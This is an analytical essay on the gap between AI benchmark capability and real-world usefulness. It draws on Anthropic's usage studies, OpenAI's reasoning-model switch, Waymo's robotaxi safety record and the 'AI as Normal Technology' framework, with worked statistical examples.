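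Suppose newcomers succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and veterans do 3 percentage points better on each. If half of the newcomers' tasks are easy, they succeed 70% of the time. If 60% of the veterans' tasks are easy, they succeed 75% of the time. Of the 5-point difference, 3 points come from doing the same tasks better and 2 from bringing easier ones. Anthropic's veteran users evidently brought tasks that were more likely to succeed, although their prompts took more education to understand.

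Only the 4-point figure compares people using the same model. It is slightly higher than the 3-point figure, so among people doing the same task, the veterans' models, purposes and countries must on balance have been associated with lower success.

Anthropic's controls may also have removed part of the benefit of practice. Paying users chose Opus, then Anthropic's strongest class of model, for 55% of computing tasks but only 45% of educational ones. Someone who has learned when to switch to Opus will get better results, but a regression that holds the model equal leaves that gain out of the estimated effect of experience. Controlling for the task likewise leaves out the benefit of learning what not to ask Claude, which is like the benefit the walker on Gans's bridge got from learning which spans to cross. If that learning is why veterans bring easier tasks, the 5-point figure is closer to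 the full effect of experience than the 3-point one.

### Learning, or different people?

Anthropic favours learning by doing as the explanation. People who had used Claude for longer went back and forth with it more and were less likely to hand over a whole task with one instruction. If Anthropic is right, the hours they spent learning were an unrecorded investment, like the retraining behind the productivity J-curve. But going back and forth takes time on every task, and success rates don't measure that time.

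The long-standing users may also have differed from newer ones from the start. The kinds of request whose users had, on average, been around longest included AI research and startup fundraising, while those with the newest users included haikus and food for a party. Giving each task its own constant controls for differences between tasks, but not for differences between people with the same task, such as a programmer and a schoolteacher who both want help with a spreadsheet.

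Average success can also rise because people who get worse results stop using Claude. Suppose 100 people sign up, and Claude succeeds with 80% of requests from half of them but only 60% from the other half, whose work suits it less well. The average is 70%. If half of the second group give up within six months, the average for the remaining 75 people is 73.3%. Success has risen by more than 3 percentage points without anyone learning anything. Here reliability affects who keeps using Claude, which is the reverse of learning by doing, where use raises reliability.

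Anthropic acknowledges both problems, and its later work shows how hard they are to avoid. *Cadences*, its report on usage in the spring of 2026, didn't repeat the comparison of success rates. It again used time since sign-up, which had stood for experience in March, but now as a proxy for enthusiasm, the main rival explanation, because it distinguishes early adopters from late ones.

Following the same person over time removes fixed differences between people. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, did this with the company's own staff and found that an employee's output rose as they adopted new AI tools. However, new tools often come with new models, so this comparison may not hold the model fixed. As with coding agents, people may also take up a tool just when they have a lot to produce.

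A further problem is that Claude graded its own conversations. Suppose it passes a share $h$ of real successes and a share $f$ of failures that look like successes. If the true success rate is $P$, the measured rate is

$$hP + f(1-P) = f + (h-f)P.$$

If Claude makes these mistakes equally often for both groups, the measured difference is too small. With $h$ at 95% and $f$ at 35%, a measured difference of 4 points would mean a true one of 6.7. But if Claude makes them more often for one group, it can measure a difference where there is none. If both groups succeed 60% of the time, and Claude passes 45% of the veterans' failures but 35% of the newcomers', the veterans will appear 4 points better. This could happen if veterans who notice an error quietly fix it while newcomers complain about it in the chat.

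Even if the whole 4 points comes from learning, it is small compared with the 17 points that the dental surgery in the earlier example gained from preparation. But the measure is crude. Someone who signed up seven months ago and has used Claude twice counts as an experienced user, so it probably understates the effect of real practice. The surgery also made changes that practice with a chatbot would not, such as correcting its calendar.

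### Knowing the subject

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude again judged whether each session had succeeded, but the study also used a stricter measure, "verified" success, which required firm evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests, saved work or the user's confirmation. Claude separately rated how much the user seemed to know about the task. Sessions with apparent novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or better.

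The rating measures expertise in the task's subject, not practice with AI or programming. An accountant who has never programmed in Python but knows exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must enforce counts as an expert. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%, a much smaller gap than the one between novices and other users. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time and other users 5 to 7%.

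This effect looks much bigger than the 4 points for experience with Claude, but the evidence for it is weaker. Anthropic compared sessions from the same month, with the same kind of work, subject, estimated value and broad type of occupation, but it didn't control for which model was used. The expertise ratings also overlap with the outcome, because one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. Confusion in a session could therefore both make it fail and make the user look like a novice.

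If the effect is real, it fits neither explanation of the usefulness gap well. Benchmark questions usually come from people who know the subject and state precisely what they want, so a benchmark resembles an expert's session more than a novice's. A novice will get worse results than the score implied, so the score is wrong for the novice, but it may be exactly right for anyone who can describe the task properly. Slow adoption doesn't explain the novice's worse results either, because the novice already uses AI and lacks only knowledge of accounting.

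A well-known study of customer support, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), seems to point the other way. It followed 5,172 workers while their company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled gained most, while the best workers became slightly faster but did slightly worse work.

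The results are compatible, because the support study measured how much people gained from AI and Anthropic measured how well they did with it. If, to use invented numbers, Claude Code raised a novice's success rate from 1% to 15% and an expert's from 25% to 33%, the expert would still succeed more than twice as often, but the novice would have gained more. Anthropic has no figures for the same people working without Claude, so its data can't show who gained.

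The tools also differed in how much their users needed to know. The support assistant was trained on the company's past conversations, so it could pass on the best workers' methods to people who didn't yet know them. A novice using Claude Code has to supply the knowledge of the problem. AI partly substituted for expertise in the call centre, but it looks more like a complement to expertise in Claude Code. A company whose inexperienced staff get little from a general-purpose agent might therefore solve the problem by training them, or by buying software that already contains what they would have learned.

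### One model in different software

Researchers can measure what software adds by running the same model through the same test with different scaffolds. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues did this in *SWE-agent* (2024) with GPT-4 Turbo, which is now long out of date. They used 300 problems from SWE-bench, the larger benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified was later selected. The model solved 11% of them with an ordinary command line and 18% with commands designed for a language model to view, search and edit files.

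Adding tools did not always help. When the researchers replaced their search command with one that showed results one at a time, the score fell to 12%, below the 15.7% achieved with no special search command. A buyer who adds badly designed software could therefore make a good model look unreliable.

The command line is also a scaffold, so the 11 points can't be credited to the model alone. A stronger model might also gain fewer than 7 points from the new commands because it performs better without them, or more because it can use them better.

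Who has to build the scaffold matters more to a buyer. If the developer includes the better commands in the product, the buyer gets the 18% without doing anything, and the scaffold is part of what the score measures. If the developer built them for the test and sells only the version with the command line, a buyer who expected 18% gets 11%, but could gain the other 7 points by building the commands. As with the dental surgery's emails, the shortfall is measurement error or diffusion lag depending on which version of the AI one means, so adding the two would count the 7 points twice.

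Publishing the scaffold with the score would remove the ambiguity. A buyer who knew that the 18% depended on special commands would not be misled, and could decide whether 7 points justified building them.

Software also changes how much of a task people hand over. In *Cadences*, Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5, in Claude Code and in its products for chat and office work. The average rating was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. People used the strongest models far more often in Claude Code, but the difference was still 0.26 points in conversations with the mid-sized model, Sonnet. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post took one prompt.

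These figures measure delegation, not success, and the single-prompt posts may have been worse. Users also choose the product, and those who want to hand over a whole task have a reason to choose Claude Code. Still, the comparison is a reason to read usage data cautiously. An employee who gives the AI small tasks in a chat window may look timid, but might delegate much more if the employer bought different software for the same model.

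Companies can also reorganise the work itself. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports that people at 58 companies often said their most valuable uses of AI involved reorganising roles and workplaces. All 58 companies were Anthropic customers, and these accounts don't show what the same model would have achieved without the reorganisation.

### The automatic switch in ChatGPT

With GPT-5, OpenAI changed how people used AI without asking them to learn or build anything. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, which takes longer but often gives better results on hard questions. ChatGPT had offered such models for nearly a year, but users had to pick them from a menu. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, as a unified system that determines when to answer quickly and when to think longer.

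Within days, the share of users who used reasoning on a given day rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan. Willison (2025) quoted these figures from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and remarked on how few people had used the old menu to upgrade.

This is the closest case so far to diffusion lag on its own. Better answers were available but hardly anyone was getting them, and use of the reasoning models multiplied as soon as the software made the choice for users. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) cited the figure of under 1% as evidence that AI spreads slowly, but applied it to all users, although Altman's figure was only for free users.

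A daily figure misses most people who use reasoning only occasionally. If every user had one hard question a month and used reasoning for it, only about 3% would do so on a given day. Under 1% is low even by that modest standard, but these figures don't show that 99% of users were wasting the technology or that 7% is too low.

The model didn't stay quite the same either, because the switch arrived with GPT-5. People who began using reasoning in August were using a newer version than the one they had ignored in July, and some may have been trying out a new product. Altman's figures measure how often ChatGPT used reasoning, not whether the answers were more useful. Some users complained that the switch was opaque and didn't always pick the most capable version, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle auto, fast and thinking modes*, and OpenAI soon let them choose between modes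 again.

Four months later OpenAI removed the switch for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan, but kept it for Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 11 December 2025 say that free and Go users would now get quick answers by default and could select reasoning from a menu, and give the reason as "to maximize choice". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, relaying a report in WIRED, gives two other reasons. Reasoning costs OpenAI more, and a source said that the switch had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day because reasoning could take minutes. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treats the change mainly as a way to save money.

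### Were the old choices reasonable?

If people left ChatGPT because it was slow, some of those who had ignored the reasoning models may have been right to. Reasoning is worth the wait when

$$(p_r - p_q)\,v > ct,$$

where $p_r$ and $p_q$ are the chances that a reasoned and a quick answer will be right, $v$ is the value of a right answer, $t$ is the extra wait in minutes, and $c$ is what a minute of waiting costs the user.

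Suppose reasoning takes two minutes longer and the user would pay 10 pence to avoid each minute of waiting. For a recipe, a right answer is worth £1, and reasoning raises the chance of getting one from 97% to 98%. That is a gain of 1 penny for a wait that costs 20 pence. For a tax question, a right answer is worth £20, and reasoning raises the chance from 70% to 90%. That is a gain of £4, and the wait still costs 20 pence.

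Someone who never uses reasoning loses £11.40 if 3 of her next 100 questions are about tax and the rest are about recipes. That is a real diffusion lag, even though she is right not to use reasoning for the other 97. Software that automatically switched reasoning on for the three tax questions would recover the whole amount, even if she didn't know reasoning models existed. But each recipe question it delayed would cost her 19 pence, so delaying 60 of them would cancel the gain. The benefit of changing the default therefore depends on how reliably the software chooses when to use reasoning.

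The reported fall in daily users doesn't prove that reasoning wasn't worth the wait. People notice a two-minute delay at once but may never learn that a quick answer about their tax was wrong. OpenAI's later changes are better evidence that speed mattered to people who knew what they were choosing. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking, which many users had selected themselves, because it had observed that they preferred faster responses. It shortened the time slightly again in February, after more testing.

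OpenAI could test the explanations against each other with its own records. For four months, free users had been given reasoning without having to find it in a menu. If they had ignored it before only because they didn't know about it, many should have kept using it by selecting it by hand once OpenAI removed the automatic switch. If use fell back below 1%, either they hadn't thought it worth the wait or they had never noticed which answers came from it. OpenAI would have to allow for the release of GPT-5.2 on the day it removed the switch. The switch's arrival had also coincided with a change of model.

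Cost is a separate obstacle, because OpenAI pays for the extra computation that reasoning requires and free users don't. If OpenAI withheld reasoning partly to save money, then the cost of computation explains part of the gap between what its models could do and what free users got from them. That part would not be due to slow adoption, and it could exist even if the benchmark scores were accurate.

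OpenAI published its report on capability overhang a month after removing the switch. Its main comparison covered only Plus subscribers, who still had automatic access. Among them, heavy users got almost three times as much reasoning per message as the typical user. The software was choosing for many subscribers, so the difference need not mean that typical users were failing to select reasoning from the menu. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* points out that OpenAI would profit from the extra use.

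The report's comparison of countries has the same selection problem as Anthropic's comparison of veterans and newcomers. Subscribers in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam used the most reasoning on average. OpenAI points out that $20 a month is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so the people who pay it there are probably unusually keen users.

The loss from ignoring reasoning also shrinks as quick answers improve. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a new default model for free users, GPT-5.6 Luna, with a "Think" button for harder questions. Free users still had to choose Think by hand in the autumn, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. In OpenAI's own test on financial, medical and legal questions, answers containing a factual error were 62% less common with Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, an earlier model built for quick answers. If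 the same reduction applied to the tax question, the chance of a wrong quick answer would fall from 30% to 11.4%. If reasoning were still right 90% of the time, it would then add only 28 pence of value for a wait that costs 20 pence. Almost all of this user's diffusion lag would have disappeared without her ever pressing the button.

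## Driverless cars: reliability that grew through use

Passengers in a driverless taxi don't need to write good prompts or choose a reasoning model, but the technology still took 25 years to go from an impressive demonstration to a public service. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon University minivan steered itself for 98% of a trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while two researchers worked the accelerator and brakes. In 2005 five vehicles with nobody inside finished a 132-mile desert race organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Google started its self-driving project, now called Waymo, in 2009.

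In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin forecast that ordinary people would have access to driverless cars within five years. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited scale, Austin in 2024. These dates come from *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group.

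Forecasts were still too optimistic once the service was running. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* noted that weekly rides had grown from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and projected a million by early 2026. Waymo reported a little over 400,000 in February 2026, according to Joshua Hong's *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026). By November it was giving more than half a million a week, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Hong counted 15 US cities where it operated. Alphabet's chief executive announced that Waymo's cars had driven over 300 million autonomous miles by late October, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

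### Why a demonstration is weak evidence of safety

Serious crashes are so rare that a dangerous car can drive a long way without one. If crashes happen at a constant rate of $r$ per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without a crash is about $e^{-rn}$, which falls to 5% when $rn$ is about 3. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $r$, a company therefore needs about

$$n = \frac{3}{r}$$

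miles without a crash. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is also why the freight forwarder's agent needed 300 successes in a row to rule out a 1% failure rate.

By 2010 Google's cars had completed ten difficult routes of 100 miles each without a person taking over. By the rule of three, those 1,000 miles could show only that the cars needed help less than once every 333 miles. US drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles, according to national figures that Waymo cites. A car would have to drive about 900,000 miles without such a crash to show that it does at least as well.

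Deaths are much rarer. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at between 1.1 and 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. To show a rate below 1.2, a company would need 250 million miles without a fatal crash, or nearly 400 million with one. A test fleet of 100 cars, each covering 200 miles a day, would take 34 years to drive 250 million miles. Waymo's present fleet could do it in a little over a year if it averages about eight miles per ride, as it does in California.

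So a service must be large before it can produce all the evidence that would justify its size, though evidence about more common crashes comes sooner. Waymo (2023) reported two police-reportable collisions in its first million driverless miles. That is below the human average of 3.3 per million, but two collisions are too few to rule out a true rate as high as 6.3. By October 2023 the cars had driven 7.14 million miles, and Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found an injury-crash rate 85% below that of human drivers, or 80% in the version that *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites. Measuring the rate of serious injuries took tens of millions of miles, and death rates still can't be compared reliably with those of human drivers.

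### How the cars compare with human drivers

Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The second figure implies about three such crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers.

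The human figures come from police reports and mileage estimates for the same areas, with more weight on the districts where Waymo drives most. They cover all drivers, including drunk and tired ones. Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 74%.

IIHS independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers, using crashes from 2021 to 2024 and about 50 million driverless miles. Because companies must report even minor incidents to the federal government, IIHS counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate overall but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. This method may understate Waymo's advantage, because human drivers leave around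 half of all crashes unreported, including many that a reasonable person would have reported.

In three cities, Waymo's cars had no crashes that caused serious injury or death. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in each, but the rule of three shows how much the strength of the evidence differs among them. Rates in the table are per million miles.

| City | Driverless miles | Highest rate the data allow, at 95% confidence | Human rate |
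|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

By this measure, the cars are clearly safer than human drivers in Los Angeles and narrowly pass in Austin. Average human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over the distance Waymo drove in Atlanta, so cars that were no safer would still have a 15% chance of having none.

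The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and pools all versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to the cars make it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that older versions drove. If a company waited for 250 million miles of evidence about each version, it could rarely update its software.

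### Did use make the cars more reliable?

Any improvement is not visible in the pooled figures, but Waymo also gives an earlier total of 34 crashes in which an airbag went off, over 71.1 million miles. The latest figures imply about 80 such crashes over 271.3 million miles, which leaves about 46 in the most recent 200 million. The rate therefore fell from 0.48 to 0.23 per million miles, while the human benchmark hardly changed. A drop this large is unlikely to be chance, though Waymo sometimes revises its counting methods and the later miles include new cities.

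Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how driving could have caused the improvement. An AI "critic" searches the millions of miles the cars drive each week for bad driving, so that engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases. The company also runs simulations in which other traffic reacts to the car, so it can practise situations rare on the road. But Waymo was also improving its models and sensors over the same years, and doesn't report how much of the gain came from experience on the road.

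Some faults also persisted through heavy use. Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. By June 2026 it had recalled nearly 4,000 cars after its vehicles entered closed construction zones more than a dozen times (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). It had paused freeway rides in May, and it gradually resumed them from late July after making corrections. On 5 November three of its cars drove into another closed construction zone. Six days later California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company then stopped freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

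Waymo told Sataua that the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The incidents would not have worsened Waymo's crash statistics even if the statistics had included freeways. The regulator was judging an aspect of reliability that the statistics do not measure.

The earlier pause may also have reduced ridership. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that weekly rides in California fell from about 315,000 in June to an average of 288,000 in July and August, then rose to 357,000 in September as freeway access returned. The timing fits this explanation, though other things also changed over the summer.

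Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost far more after a single crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because officials concluded that Cruise had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

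One crash could not show that Cruise's cars were worse than human drivers on average. IIHS counted 50 crashes involving Cruise vehicles that were serious enough to report to the police, but outsiders couldn't calculate a crash rate because Cruise's mileage wasn't available. The suspension also ended the driving that Cruise could have learned from.

### Maps, remote staff and depots

Waymo supports its driving software with detailed maps and remote workers. The company makes the maps before opening in a city and describes them as a kind of memory. They help the car in poor visibility and free its computer to handle whatever is new, such as a detour. When a situation is ambiguous, the car can request information from a remote worker.

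Hubbard reports 161,824 remote-assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, or one for every 206 miles. That is about four stops per 100 rides, though some happened while the car was empty. Without remote staff, some of the cars might eventually have continued on their own, but others would have blocked the road. Depot staff charge and service the cars, which lets each car give more rides but doesn't improve its driving.

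These are complementary investments that raise the effective capability of the same driving software. In the dental surgery the customer made them, but here Waymo makes nearly all of them itself. Passengers can't do much to make the car more reliable, so we would learn little about why the service took so long by comparing practised passengers with new ones.

### Dividing the delay with hindsight

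Brin's forecast implied public access by 2017, but Waymo first opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, in Phoenix. Most of the three-year delay probably came from people overrating the early cars. Regulation and cost explain little of it, because Arizona put few legal obstacles in the way of driverless cars and Google had plenty of money. The cars may have been safe enough somewhat earlier, but Waymo had driven too few miles to know.

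Driverless service opened in San Francisco two years after Phoenix. California's permits were stricter, but the driving was also harder. In Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The delay therefore can't all be attributed to regulators.

Regulation is easier to identify as a cause of delay once a system is ready. In August 2026 California approved Waymo's expansion into Sacramento, San Diego and other areas. If the cars could already have driven there safely, the time Waymo spent waiting for approval was diffusion lag. A delay would also be diffusion lag in a city where Waymo had permission and a safe system but no cars to send.

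The missed projection of a million weekly rides by early 2026 also looks more like the result of slow expansion than of overrated driving, because Waymo already had a good safety record in its existing cities. Running a fleet is expensive. Joshua Hong reports that Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo also had to introduce a new vehicle, the Ojai, which first carried public riders in 2026 (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

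But a shortage of cars doesn't explain everything. Hubbard found that 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California in the third quarter had no passenger, up from 41.1% in the second. The fleet may have grown faster than demand, in which case more cars would not have meant many more rides, or Waymo may have been using empty cars to prepare new areas.

The years of small-scale service after 2020 are the hardest to attribute to either slow adoption or poor reliability. Cars that already seemed safer than human drivers were serving only a few districts, which supports the first explanation. But the cars hadn't driven enough miles for anyone to know how safe they were, and their airbag-crash rate later fell by half, which supports the second. Both explanations are right, because the limited service was producing the improvement and the evidence that allowed it to expand.

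If regulators and investors had given Waymo ten times as many cars in 2020, it would have gathered its miles sooner, but with a less reliable car, so it would probably have had more crashes per mile. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that putting cars on the road when they are only slightly safer than people prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That benefit depends on the service surviving its early crashes, and Cruise's did not. Faster adoption might therefore have saved years or lost them, and we can't determine how many even in hindsight.

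Waymo has dealt with this by expanding in stages. In Dallas, it began in February 2026 with people from an interest list and had carried nearly 150,000 of them by the time it opened to everyone in August, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). It planned to test driverless cars on the city's freeways before taking passengers there. Expanding in stages limits the harm from undiscovered faults, but it also delays rides that would have gone well.

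### How software agents differ

A company can supply a software agent to a million customers without building vehicles or depots, although it can run short of computing capacity. Many of an agent's mistakes also do less harm and are easier to undo. The freight forwarder can test its agent on last year's declarations and discard the results. Recorded traffic is less useful for testing a driverless car, because the other vehicles in the recording can't react when the car brakes. Software agents should therefore be able to gain experience faster and with less risk than driverless cars, at least in work where someone notices the mistakes.

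Noticing failures may be the harder part. Police and insurers have recorded human crashes for decades, and governments estimate how far people drive, so researchers can compare Waymo with human drivers. Few offices know how often their clerks get a customs code wrong. Waymo also operates its own cars and gets the data from every mile, while a freight forwarder that discovers its AI agent's weaknesses may never tell the developer. If customers don't report faults, a million of them could use an agent for years and each learn to work around the same one, without the agent becoming more reliable.

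## "AI as Normal Technology": a framework that contains both explanations

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. By "normal" they mean that AI has to go through the same stages as earlier technologies, and that something limits the speed of each stage. Some of these limits concern how well AI works and others how quickly people change, so the framework allows for both explanations of the usefulness gap.

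### The stages and their limits

In the essay, *invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, and *innovation* is the development of products that use them. *Adoption* and *diffusion* come next, and wide diffusion may require firms to reorganise and governments to change laws.

Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, split diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, each with its own measure and speed limits. The uplift studies in the table compare people who have a tool with people who don't.

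| Stage | Example | Measure | Speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Uplift studies | The last stretch from model to product; the gap between capability and reliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisational change; laws and norms |

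Measurement error arises when people judge products by benchmarks, which measure methods. The essay's best-known example is the bar exam, which US lawyers take to qualify. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of test takers, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at retrieving. Narayanan points out that lawyers don't answer bar exam questions all day. He and Kapoor add that the most important work is often the hardest to test. Sorting legal requests by area of law has right answers, so it can be scored in a benchmark. Preparing a court filing has no single right answer, and automating it would change the profession far more.

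In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan's slides show radiology jobs projected to grow for decades. He suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks, and he doesn't think the growth is due to any identified skill at which radiologists beat AI.

Reading scans is part of a radiologist's work, unlike answering exam questions. A model could read scans as well as its score implied, and a hospital could use it every day, yet still need all its radiologists. There would then be no measurement error for the task and no diffusion lag. The mistake would be assuming that a system that can do the task can do the job. Employment is also a poor measure of AI's usefulness, because cheaper readings might lead doctors to order more scans.

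The essay's evidence for slow diffusion includes a case of measurement error. Epic, a hospital software company, had a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. That made sepsis easy to "predict" in old records, but a hospital needs the warning before the doctor acts. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the tool to explain why organisations making high-stakes decisions still rely on decades-old statistical methods. They count the resulting delay as slow diffusion, but a hospital that put off buying this tool would have been right to doubt its reliability.

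### A chain that is also a loop

If each stage simply followed the one before, Narayanan's measures would suggest a way to divide the usefulness gap. Suppose a benchmark implies that a tool could save 40 hours in every 100. An uplift study finds that it saves only half as much, and a survey finds that people use it for 30% of the work it suits. The actual saving is

$$40 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 6 \text{ hours.}$$

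On a logarithmic scale, the tool's poorer performance accounts for 37% of the shortfall and light use for the other 63%, whichever we count first.

But the framework also contains a feedback loop. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan said that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but that it will often have to do so while performing real tasks inside real organisations. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, like the dental surgery's knowledge that its hygienist isn't free on Thursdays. Privacy rules may also stop organisations from sharing what their AI systems learn, so each system may have to learn separately. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, describes the result as a cycle in which later stages depend on earlier ones, which advance only through feedback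 from the later ones.

Suppose people start using the tool for 60% of the work instead of 30%, and the developer learns enough from the extra failures to raise the 0.5 to 0.6. The saving rises to 14.4 hours, of which 2.4 come from the better tool. Someone comparing the two versions would credit those 2.4 hours to the developer, but the tool improved only because people used the old version more. For the freight forwarder, better reliability led to reorganised work. In both cases one cause changes the other, so logarithms can't separate them.

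### How much experience does AI need?

The loop slows AI down only if AI needs a lot of real-world experience. If a system must see $N$ real cases to become reliable at a job, and users supply $A$ useful cases a week, the wait in weeks is

$$T = \frac{N}{A}.$$

Narayanan's argument is about $A$, which grows with adoption. Cotra replies that better AI could shrink $N$, because a system might learn most of what it needs from games, code and simulations. She imagined that ten million practice runs on video games might reduce the number of real examples an AI lawyer needs from ten million to 10,000. If law firms supplied 1,000 useful cases a week, the wait would fall from about 190 years to ten weeks. Her numbers are illustrative, but the speed limit depends heavily on $N$, which nobody has measured.

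Scott Alexander and his co-authors make a similar argument in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by the AI Futures Project, the group known for the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*. They point out that some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so nothing about driving itself requires decades of experience. The comparison leaves out the sixteen years a teenager has already spent learning how roads, objects and people behave. But that earlier learning supports Cotra's case, because it is an example of experience in one setting reducing the amount needed in another.

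Cotra also suspects that AI is unreliable mainly because it lacks one or two abilities, such as noticing and correcting its own mistakes. If the forwarder's weaker agent caught and fixed three quarters of its own mistakes, it would become as reliable as the better one without any more experience of customs work.

An agent can catch a mistake by checking its own work only if the information it has shows that something is wrong. It might notice that an invoice doesn't add up, but it couldn't discover that the hygienist is unavailable if the calendar shows her as free. Cotra's argument is therefore stronger for mistakes in reasoning, and Narayanan's for facts that only people in the organisation know. Narayanan conceded that the gap between capability and reliability could close quickly, though he thought it would probably take a long time.

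He also distinguished the amount of experience AI needs from the damage its mistakes do while it learns. He already found AI tools that write research reports more useful than agents that shop, because writing a report isn't a real-world action that can do much damage. Deployment of a system that needed only 10,000 real cases to learn from might still be delayed if its first thousand errors would do too much damage.

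### Which barriers could a better model remove?

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor summarised their economic argument as "diffusion barriers won't be overcome through capability improvement". If this applies to every barrier, it is hard to reconcile with the loop, since some barriers exist only because AI makes mistakes.

It does fit coordination problems. "AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. A more accurate agent wouldn't help there, or where a law reserved a task for a licensed person.

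"AI as Normal Technology" also finds that AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't slowing it down, and that competition can cancel the gains. If two opposing law firms each use AI to file twice as many motions, both have adopted a reliable tool, but their clients may be no better off. Some of the value people might expect from benchmark scores can therefore fail to appear even when the benchmarks are accurate and adoption isn't slow.

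The statement doesn't fit distrust caused by errors. If a firm checks every step because a third of its agent's declarations are wrong, a better agent removes the reason for checking. The firm may take a while to notice the improvement, but the improvement has to come first. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that reliability limits innovation and that their statement is only about diffusion. But the slides list safety as a limit on adoption, and the sepsis tool shows that safety concerns are often about errors. Their statement holds for all diffusion barriers only if we reclassify every barrier that a better model would remove.

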